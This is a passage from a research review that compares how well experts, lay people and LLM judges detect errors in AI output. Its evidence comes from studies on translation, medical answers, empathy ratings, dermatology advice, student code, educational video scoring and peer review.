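Machine translation has the longest record of comparing expert and lay evaluators. In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, based on the judgments of bilingual crowdworkers who rated one sentence at a time. *Attaining the Unattainable* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who had no translation qualifications. These evaluators saw the neighbouring sentences when ranking the human, Microsoft and Google translations.

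Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which estimates each competitor's strength from many pairwise comparisons. For articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals' rankings produced scores of 2.25 for the human translation and 1.20 for Microsoft's, a statistically significant difference. The non-experts' rankings produced scores of 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.130 for the non-experts. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

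Carelessness could explain part of this result, because an evaluator who ranks some sentences carelessly will pull all the scores closer together. But the scores also suggest that the non-experts had particular trouble with subtle faults. Their difference between Microsoft and Google, which was large and presumably easy to see, was 69% of the professionals', while their difference between the human translation and Microsoft was only 37% of the professionals'. This evidence is tentative because there were only two professionals, and they agreed little with each other.

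Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took translations from the 2020 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and had crowdworkers and professional translators rate them on the same scale from 0 to 6. Human translators had produced some of the translations. The table shows the average ratings for a selection.

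| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | |
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine, according to professionals | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine, according to professionals | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| **Chinese to English** | | |
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| Best machine, according to professionals | 5.04 | 4.03 |
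| Best machine, according to crowdworkers | 5.11 | 3.98 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh out of ten. WMT's original crowdworkers, who compared each translation with a reference translation, had ranked that human translation last. However, the crowdworkers' ranking for Chinese to English depends on differences of a few hundredths of a point, so they may have been unable to tell the translations apart. For English to German, the crowdworkers agreed with the professionals about the top two.

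Human P is more informative. Linguists produced it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could while keeping the meaning. The professionals rated it 0.37 points above the best machine translation, while the crowdworkers rated it 0.07 points below. Careless ratings would shrink that difference but probably wouldn't reverse it. Freitag and colleagues think the crowdworkers preferred literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. If so, they marked down good work that looked unfamiliar, and their lower rating of Human P reflects false alarms more than missed errors.

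Freitag and colleagues also had professionals mark and classify every error they found, up to five per segment (roughly a sentence). Human translations into English received about 3.5 penalty points per segment, and the best machine translation received 5.0. Crowdworkers didn't do this task, so the study can't show which errors they missed. Strictness also varied among the professionals, from 3.5 points per segment to 6.3 across the six who rated Chinese to English. A study with only one or two experts could therefore get very different gaps depending on whom it hired.

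#### Time as well as training

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring detection because it counts the errors that three groups marked in the same English-to-Russian translations. The groups were WMT's annotators from 2024; in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with tested English but did not need a translation background; and 13 professional translators who had passed editing tests and interviews.

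| Group | Errors per segment | Major errors | Minor errors | Median time per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 34 seconds |
| In-house evaluators | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 | 2.5 minutes |
| Expert translators | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 | 6.3 minutes |

Using the same annotation method, the in-house evaluators found five times as many errors as WMT's annotators. They also spent over four times as long, so both groups marked a little over one error per minute. WMT's annotators were professionals too, which suggests that being a professional does little to help someone find errors in only half a minute.

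The expert translators found 1.32 more errors per segment than the in-house evaluators, of which only 0.06 were major, 0.93 were minor, and 0.33 belonged to a category for trivial issues that the in-house evaluators' method lacked. If these counts reflect real errors, people without translation training found almost as many major errors as experts did once they had a few minutes to look, though the two groups may not have found the same ones. Popov and colleagues also had no independent labels, so they could not say how many of the additional errors were real.

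*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators marked errors in translations for half of the 30 language pairs, while automatic measures alone scored the rest. The organisers chose broadly accessible texts, such as news, fiction and social media, so that annotators wouldn't need expertise in a subject such as medicine. Humans also evaluate the systems in the 2026 competition (WMT, 2026). Relying on professionals avoids the problem that Freitag and colleagues found, but it can't show whether crowdworkers would still give different verdicts.

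Checking whether evaluators prefer human translations has also become a poor test of skill. In the 2025 competition, human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the study by Popov and colleagues, expert translators gave one machine translation system a better error score than the human translator and rated the two almost equally overall. An evaluator who couldn't distinguish human from machine translation in 2018 was probably missing something, but one who rates them equally today may be right, so researchers have to look at specific errors.

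### Medical answers with a second round of checking

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, looked at specific errors and added a second group of people to decide which ones were real. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 in which they had told the chatbot to insert a factual error. Twenty first-pass annotators (eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers) then went through the answers section by section.

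Cecil and Freedman also had OpenAI's GPT-5 check each section. If the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, the section usually went to two further reviewers, a general practitioner and a fact-checker (an online worker who had passed a recruitment platform's skills test). Each saw the earlier comments and decided whether the section contained an error. An individual first-pass annotator detected 21% of the errors according to the practitioners' verdicts and 20% according to the fact-checkers'.

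Medical professionals detected the fewest errors, the opposite of what one would expect. Judged against the practitioners' verdicts, AI researchers detected 37% of errors, students 22% and medical professionals 12%. The figures were nearly the same when judged against the fact-checkers' verdicts. If the AI researchers are treated as novices in medicine, the expert detection rate minus the novice rate is −25 percentage points.

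The difference between the groups probably has more to do with looking things up than with medical knowledge, so it does not show that these errors were easier for non-doctors to notice. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on what they already knew. The groups also judged different, non-random selections of sections. A stricter threshold for flagging does not seem to explain the professionals' low rate. People who flag only the clearest errors should have a larger share of their flags upheld, but the practitioners upheld 80% of the professionals' flags, compared with 90% of the AI researchers'.

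Some of the missed errors may have been outside the annotators' job. Their guidelines did not require them to verify references, but the adjudicators could count an incorrect citation as an error. Of the sections that practitioners judged faulty, 21% had comments about citations and 22% had comments about missing information. However, the adjudicators never saw most of the sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had passed as correct. Any errors in those sections are missing from the total, which makes the detection rates look better than they were.

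GPT-5's measured precision depended heavily on which labels were used. The first-pass annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. When Cecil and Freedman used only sections on which those annotators agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. With the adjudicators' verdicts added, the figure was 90%. A researcher with only the first set of labels would have thought that almost all of GPT-5's flags were false alarms, when most identified errors that the first-pass annotators had missed.

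People judged whole answers even less reliably than individual sections. When every section of a short answer contained an error, they most often rated the answer as fully accurate overall. This is worrying because ordinary readers seldom check answers section by section.

### When disagreement is not a missed error

Experts and novices can notice the same things and still reach different verdicts. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. They asked each person to write criteria for judging chatbot answers, first from the request alone and then after reading three answers.

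The experts wrote criteria based on professional knowledge. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. Lay participants generally cared more about whether an answer was practical, well laid out and easy to follow.

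For a question about weight loss, one dietitian's criteria ruled out recommending specific diets such as the ketogenic diet. A lay reader could understand such a recommendation and see no problem with it. A study that counted the recommendation as an error would record that the lay reader had missed it, although the lay reader and the dietitian might instead disagree about what a good answer should contain. Szymanski and colleagues studied criteria and did not measure how many errors anyone found, so their work can't show how often this happens.

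One way to separate the two possibilities is to show people the objection afterwards. A reader who then agrees that the answer was wrong had missed an error, and one who understands the objection but rejects it has a different standard. Cecil and Freedman's data include something similar for experts. The practitioners initially saw no error in 22% of their judgements. After reading the earlier comments, they changed their minds in about a third of those cases, mostly to report a minor error. The method's weakness is that a persuasive but wrong comment could also change someone's mind.

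#### Judging empathy

The problem is worse when there is no fact to check. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts, crowdworkers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one party described a personal problem and a person offered support. They used 21 questions from four rating schemes. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts but only 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (They used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.)

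The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the replies that experts judged dismissive in that rating scheme.

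One of the schemes asked how far a reply would make the person feel understood, accepted or cared for, and for nine of its questions Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to what those people had reported, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The recipients would seem to be the best authority on how a reply made them feel, so the crowdworkers may not have been failing to notice bad replies. Kumar and colleagues caution that politeness may have inflated both the crowdworkers' ratings and the recipients'. Even so, a detection gap that used the experts' ratings as labels would assume that the experts were right, which is the point in dispute.

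#### Noise and deception

Lay annotators may also miss errors because they are tired, hurried or clicking at random. Combining several people's judgements can lower the measured detection rate further. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected four judgements of each output and used the majority verdict, counting a tie as half a flag. If each person independently has a 20% chance of noticing an error, a majority will notice it only 3% of the time and a tie will occur 15% of the time. The combined detection rate is then about 10%, half the individual rate. The researchers used a similar procedure in the assertiveness experiment, so their crowdworkers may individually have noticed more errors than the table suggests.

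Random inattention still would not explain why the crowdworkers flagged fewer assertive answers than hesitant ones. If some had clicked at random regardless of style, and the rest had noticed a constant share of errors, their overall flagging rate should have risen along with the researchers' rate, but it fell by more than two thirds. Style must therefore have affected their judgements, either by making real errors harder to notice or by making people less willing to flag anything (a change in response bias). To tell these apart, a study would need independently checked answers in both styles, including many without errors.

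Agreement between annotators isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. Novices who all believe the same plausible falsehood will agree perfectly and detect nothing. Low agreement may mean that people are guessing, or that a few of them know something the others don't. In Cecil and Freedman's study, discarding the disagreements would have removed nearly all of the errors.

### Language models as substitutes for either group

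Developers increasingly replace human evaluators with "LLM judges", large language models that rate or check other models' outputs. If an LLM judge behaved like a novice, a developer could estimate the gap cheaply by comparing its verdicts with those of a few experts. A judge that behaved like an expert could instead supply the expert labels.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 collections of human judgements, with over 70,000 items. On graded rating tasks, every model's ratings correlated more closely with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models might both rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. However, the expert and non-expert ratings mostly came from different collections covering different tasks,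 so models might have done worse on the expert collections because those tasks were harder. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, which is now old.

Newer results mostly point the other way. In the empathy study from June 2025, experts and crowdworkers rated the same conversations, which makes the comparison fairer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, slightly above the experts' agreement with each other. Its median kappa with the crowdworkers, calculated from the study's results for each question, was 0.30.

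Other studies compare models with experts but not with novices:

- *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts check answers to 101 professional tasks against lists of criteria. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them at 0.61. The model had help, since it only had to decide whether each criterion was met.
- *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and human experts choose the better of two AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. There were only ten pairs of reports, so the margin of error is wide.
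- *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an automated translation checker that locates errors as well as expert annotators do and costs about a twentieth as much. This is the most relevant of the three to the detection gap because it concerns finding errors, whereas *The Alien Space of Science* measured preferences.

A current LLM judge is therefore a poor substitute for a lay reader. A developer who used one as the "novice" would probably find a small gap and conclude that the errors were easy to notice, when people would have missed many of them. Researchers still need lay annotators to find out which errors people miss.

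The case for using an LLM judge as the expert is better but incomplete. High agreement with experts could mean that the model finds the same errors and also misses the same ones. In the medical study, GPT-5 detected 71% of the errors by the practitioners' verdicts and 80% by the fact-checkers', several times the rate of a first-pass annotator. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because GPT-5's own flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators reviewed. When Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5 and scored the new flags against the existing verdicts, the typical detection rates fell to 67% and 74%. If GPT-5 alone had supplied the labels, at least a quarter of the known errors would have counted as correct statements, and any annotator who caught one would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

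## Experiments with errors known in advance

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by settling which items are wrong before anyone judges them. They can plant errors, by taking a correct answer, changing something in it and recording the change. Or they can run a model on cases with known answers, such as skin growths that a laboratory has examined, and pick out the ones the model got wrong. In both designs, an evaluator who accepts a faulty item has missed a real error. (Researchers can also use collections of model answers that people have already searched for flaws, but this brings back the question of what the searchers overlooked.)

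Planted errors may not resemble the errors a model makes, so people may find them easier or harder to notice. Selecting the model's real mistakes avoids this problem but restricts researchers to questions with an answer key, such as whether a mole is cancerous, which a biopsy can show. No similar test can show whether a summary of a court case leaves out something important. Both kinds of experiment also tend to contain more errors than people meet in ordinary use, which may make evaluators more alert.

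### Wrong advice about skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how lay people and doctors respond to an AI system's real mistakes. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of 12 moles and decided whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier also diagnosed each mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar photographs, or a plain-language explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Half the participants answered alone first and could change their answer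 after seeing the advice, while the other half saw the advice first.

GPT-4V received the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, with an instruction to explain it to a lay person. In one case the classifier misclassified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the participants had just read about it in a tutorial, so they had good reason to find the explanation convincing.

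GPT-4V's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the classifier was wrong. The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. Because the classifier was right about ten moles in twelve, people who saw GPT-4V's explanations still improved by 7.7 points on average. Anyone looking only at overall accuracy would have missed the harm.

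The evidence that lay people follow wrong advice is strong, but it is less certain that explanations make this worse. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice was significantly larger with GPT-4V's explanations than with only the diagnosis. On the wrongly diagnosed moles alone, however, accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw explanations and people who did not.

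#### Why the doctors' results are not comparable

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They viewed photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, with no short list to choose from. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by about 2 points at most, whichever explanation they saw. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT News, reports Xu's interpretation of this difference. Clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts may use the explanation to form an opinion.

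This is plausible, but subtracting one group's loss in accuracy from the other's would not give a detection gap. Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments are "not directly comparable". Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, while the lay participants were right 69.7% of the time. If the doctors were about as accurate on the images the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those images could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if they had abandoned every correct answer.

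The number of possible answers also affects how much bad advice lowers scores. Lay people judged only whether a mole was a melanoma or harmless, so anyone who switched to the classifier's wrong diagnosis went from right to wrong. Doctors chose among more than two diseases, so they could follow bad advice by switching from one wrong diagnosis to another, with no change in score.

Experiments that give experts and novices the same known errors are rare. The closest example here is a group of 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department, writes in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*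 that doctors' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

The measure can't support such a strong conclusion, because it can mistake ignorance for deference. Each doctor or student saw two or three images that the AI had got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of naming each disease correctly would get all of those images wrong about three times in four, and so look deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would tend to look more deferential than doctors, even if they trusted the AI no more. The analysis adjusted for experience and knowledge of skin disease, but not for how accurately each person diagnosed without help.

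### Specialists who followed wrong answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found doctors much less resistant. They had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physicians saw a language model's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, then kept or changed their own. The model's mistakes were natural, and the labels came from the answer keys of existing medical exams and test sets. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

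In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%) and gave it up in 17. Random changes of mind don't explain these switches, because the study's counts imply that physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 6 of the 473 cases where the model agreed with their right answer.

The physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one did. Since the model's answer was wrong, no passage could have established it, so a physician who called a passage supportive had already missed something. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so the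 answer may have persuaded some of them first and led them to judge the citations generously.

#### Reconciling the two studies

The headline figure of 64.6% covers only physicians who started with the right answer, while Xu and colleagues reported the change in accuracy among everyone who received wrong advice. We can calculate that second measure from the counts in Chanda and colleagues. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had the right answer in 48 of those 92 before seeing the model's answer and 31 afterwards, so their accuracy fell from 52.2% to 33.7%.

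| Evaluators | Task | Unaided accuracy on all items | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people shown LLM explanations | Melanoma or harmless mole | 69.7% (all lay groups) | −21.1 points |
| Lay people shown only the diagnosis | Melanoma or harmless mole | 69.7% (all lay groups) | −14.6 points |
| Primary care physicians | Name the skin disease | 11.5% | About 0 |
| Dermatology physicians shown citations | Multiple-choice questions | 70.8% | −18.5 points |

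On this measure, the dermatology physicians lost about as much as the lay people. If expertise alone determined resistance to bad advice, they should have lost less than the primary care physicians, who know less about skin disease.

The low starting accuracy of the primary care physicians could explain much of the conflict. If they had abandoned 35% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, as the dermatology physicians did, their accuracy would have fallen from 11.5% to about 7.4%. That 4-point drop would be hard to detect in this study, where comparisons between explanation types on the wrongly diagnosed images had margins of error of about 12 points. The data therefore don't show whether the primary care physicians were as easily misled as the dermatology physicians or less so.

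Citations may also have contributed. A doctor can check GPT-4V's description of a rash against the photograph, but a textbook passage about the right disease can look like proof even if it lacks the deciding fact. The timing of the explanation is a less likely cause. Xu and colleagues found that showing doctors an LLM explanation before they had made their own diagnosis increased the share of deferential doctors by 19 points, but all the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, which should have made them less deferential.

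In the counts from Chanda and colleagues, the model and the physicians also tended to get the same questions wrong. Before seeing the model's answer, physicians were wrong in 48% of the cases where the model was wrong, compared with 27% of the cases where it was right. Physicians therefore knew less about the questions on which they needed to catch the model's mistakes, so a researcher who estimated experts' detection rate from their general exam scores would set it too high.

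Both studies measured whether people followed wrong advice, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether anyone noticed the errors.

### Bugs planted in code

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues, 2026) compared planted errors with natural ones among 917 students in a C programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described small programs in words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. The platform then ran the code against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, and the researchers called its error a natural bug.

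If the code passed, the platform asked the same model to insert a realistic bug. It created five altered versions and gave the student the first one that still ran but failed the tests. If none of the five met these conditions, the student received the correct program. One of the buggy programs counted every negative number twice, and another sorted a list in the wrong direction. The student could then edit the code or write a new prompt.

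When the first program in a session was faulty, students solved the problem at their next step 90% of the time for planted bugs and 51% for natural ones. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted success. If a student wrote a new prompt, the step counted as successful if the model's next program was correct before the platform planted another bug in it. After a planted bug, the model had already written a correct program, so asking again would usually work whether or not the student understood the problem.

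Students who edited the code themselves provide a better comparison. They fixed 92% of planted bugs and 63% of natural ones, with a median edit of 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones. These students chose to edit, so they may have been the ones who found their bug manageable. Pădurean and colleagues warn against treating the results as a causal comparison of difficulty.

Even so, the planted bugs probably differed from the natural ones. The platform planted a bug by changing a detail in a working program, while natural bugs often arose because the student's description did not match the task. A small edit can fix a changed detail, but a program based on a misunderstanding may have to be rewritten. A model asked for realistic errors may therefore produce ones that don't resemble its natural mistakes.

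The study can't show how often students noticed either kind of bug. The instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the platform showed them a failing test. About 93% of the programs in students' first exchanges were faulty, so a student who assumed every program was broken would nearly always have been right. The study also had no expert group.

A bug that is easy to repair can still be hard to notice. If a program swaps two variables, a reader without test results may reread the line several times and miss the mistake, although fixing it takes only seconds once a test points to it. Natural bugs might be easier to notice because the whole program does the wrong job. Researchers could test this by showing the same programs, without test results, to students and professional programmers.

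### Errors of different sizes

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked evaluators to judge an AI system's output and varied how wrong it was. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored them from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then rated how much they agreed with each score given by EduPanel, an AI judge. The researchers had replaced some of these scores with others at least two points away, and kept 26 of these planted errors after screening out unsuitable ones. The evaluators knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

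A planted error counted as detected if the evaluator disagreed with the score. The evaluators detected 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the AI's sound scores. The table groups the errors by size. Its last column is based on hypothetical novices who cannot tell altered scores from sound ones and disagree with 10% of both.

| Size of the error | Expert detection rate | Expert sensitivity (d′) | Gap with the imaginary novices |
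|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 | 19 points |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 | 31 points |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 | 45 points |

The same twelve evaluators judged errors of every size, so differences in expertise can't explain the rise from 29% to 55%. A general readiness to flag errors can't explain it either, because the evaluators didn't know which scores contained large errors.

With the imaginary novices, the gap is widest for the errors that are easiest to notice, which is the opposite of what a measure of concealment should show. Experts miss so many of the smaller errors that they have little advantage left, just as the gap in the Rasch model eventually shrinks as errors get harder to notice. Real novices would presumably notice some of the four-point errors, but the gap would still be wider for those than for two-point errors unless the novices' detection rate rose by more than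 26 percentage points between the two sizes.

The videos may have varied along with the size of the error. A four-point error requires changing a 1 to a 5 or a 5 to a 1, so it can occur only in a video that the AI rated at one end of the scale for that quality, and such videos may be easier to judge. The evaluators had also scored every video themselves before seeing the AI's scores, which gave them scores to compare with the AI's. Their own scores often differed from each other, so some of their objections may have reflected a difference of opinion about teaching.

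These evaluators failed to object to the planted errors in 56% of cases, but Dong and colleagues' figures imply that they moved their own score towards the planted one in only about 4%. Someone who already has an answer can overlook a mistake in the AI's answer and keep their own. A low rate of following bad advice is therefore weak evidence that people noticed it was bad.

### Expertise depends on the error

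Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that evaluators could identify only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fairer to the evaluators, who came from different subjects, but also removed the errors on which specialists would have had the greatest advantage.

One of the videos contained an error of this kind that nobody had planted. It explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed DNA copying in a stage called prophase I. Cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all twelve evaluators had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The evaluators were experts in teaching, but at least some were novices in cell biology. A researcher who treated them as experts would conclude that the error was hidden from experts, although a biologist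 would probably have noticed it.

A three-person trial by Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, illustrates the same point with planted errors. Before using a software specification to test AI agents, Fukui asked a programmer and two clinical psychologists to look for problems in it. The document described a fictional app for monitoring employees' wellbeing and contained three planted flaws:

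- **A security flaw.** The search function inserted a user's text directly into a database command, which could let an attacker run commands of their own. The programmer flagged this, and neither psychologist commented on it.
- **An ethical problem.** The app tracked employees' behaviour by default and hid the option to refuse deep in its settings. All three readers raised concerns, and one of the psychologists described the problem most fully.
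- **A contradiction.** The app had to process data in under a second, but also save it in batches once every 24 hours. Nobody identified the contradiction, although the programmer mentioned a related concern.

Three readers are far too few to estimate detection rates. If the programmer counts as the expert, the gap is 100 points for the security flaw and zero for the other two errors, one that everybody noticed and one that nobody fully noticed. If a psychologist counts as the expert instead, the programmer is a novice who catches the security flaw that the expert misses.

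The same thing happens with natural errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had a model developer and experts in several scientific fields describe what was wrong with a model's answers, which yielded 49 kinds of error. The developer and the experts both identified 20 of these, the developer alone identified 14, and the experts alone identified 15. Because these are kinds of error, the counts don't show how often anyone missed a particular mistake. But if each kind were a single error, the experts would have found 71% and the developer 69%, a gap of only 2 points, even though each side would have missed more than a quarter of the errors.

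## Errors that experts miss

The detection gap cannot exceed the expert detection rate. If experts notice 30% of a model's errors, the gap is at most 30 points, even if novices notice none. The two rates would also add up to less than 100%, and in the Rasch model this means that making the errors harder to notice would narrow the gap. The gap's usefulness as a measure therefore depends on how good the experts are, and experts have often done badly when researchers tested them on known errors.

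### Planted flaws in scientific papers

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 peer reviewers, the researchers who check manuscripts before publication, at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors deliberately inserted. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training some of the reviewers between papers made only a slight difference. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that in an experiment with nine planted errors, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none.

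Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since someone who has found one fatal flaw may see no point in listing the others. But this can't explain most of the misses. Reviewers who thought a paper might be publishable had good reason to mention any serious flaw they noticed, yet those who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the rejecting reviewers identified the most commonly detected error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of the others.

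Reviewers also miss problems that take no specialist knowledge to understand. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a test in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

These experiments had no novices, so they can't show the size of the gap, but for the first *BMJ* paper it could not have exceeded 29 points. Choosing reviewers with better credentials might not raise that limit much. *Peer Review* describes a study in which no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed.

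### Errors that experts did not look for

Ten scientists tested the error list developed by Martin-Boyle and colleagues. They judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers, which made them about as expert as an evaluator can be. They had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each read the answers aloud and commented on any problems, then went through them again with a list of 34 questions about specific types of error. For some of these types, the table shows how many scientists identified them at each stage.

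| Type of error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |

(The low numbers in the second column probably reflect how many scientists had already found these errors.)

The list helped most with fabricated citations, such as invented authors, dates or journals. One scientist identified them without the list and eight with it, although the paper's text names only five of the eight. Most of the scientists had not checked the citations until the list prompted them to. One noticed a mistake only because the model had got that scientist's own name wrong.

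The scientists clearly knew enough to recognise these errors, and a novice with the same list and a library catalogue could have found many of them too. If neither experts nor novices check citations, the gap in how often they detect fabricated ones will be close to zero. It will also be close to zero if both groups receive the list, even though the errors are then hidden from hardly anyone instead of nearly everyone.

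The experiment can't show exactly how much the list helped, because everyone used it on a second reading and might have found more errors that time anyway. The results also count scientists, so they don't show what share of the fabricated citations the scientists found. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, was small and is now old. The scientists also found the long list tiring.

Evidence from peer review is mixed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 randomised trials, found little evidence that training reviewers or giving them a checklist improved their reports. But in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who had training and an online tool were better than journals' usual review process at spotting inadequate reporting of clinical trials. A checklist probably helps more with that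 task, which is checking whether a paper includes specific information, than with judging a paper's quality. This result also shows that the gap could be negative if the less experienced group has a better tool.

### A wrong score with an AI label

Experts may also let an error stand when they have all the information they need to correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a score of 5 out of 10 for a student's five-part exercise. The teachers saw a list of which parts were correct. Some saw four correct parts, so 5 was too harsh and the fair score was 8, while the others saw only one, so 5 was too lenient and the fair score was 2. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had assigned the score.

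Each teacher then graded the exercise, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the fair score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Given score | Average distance, colleague's score | Average distance, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

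When the score was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they believed the score came from an AI. The paper's main estimate is that the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for differences between teachers such as subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but teachers left more of the error in place under either label than when the score was too harsh.

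Goulas and colleagues think that when the AI is strict, teachers "read that as competence," as Megalokonomou puts it in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. In the harsh case, the researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect to how able teachers thought the grader was. But teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying that choice. The researchers also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders even in the harsh case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label worked by making the grader seem more able.

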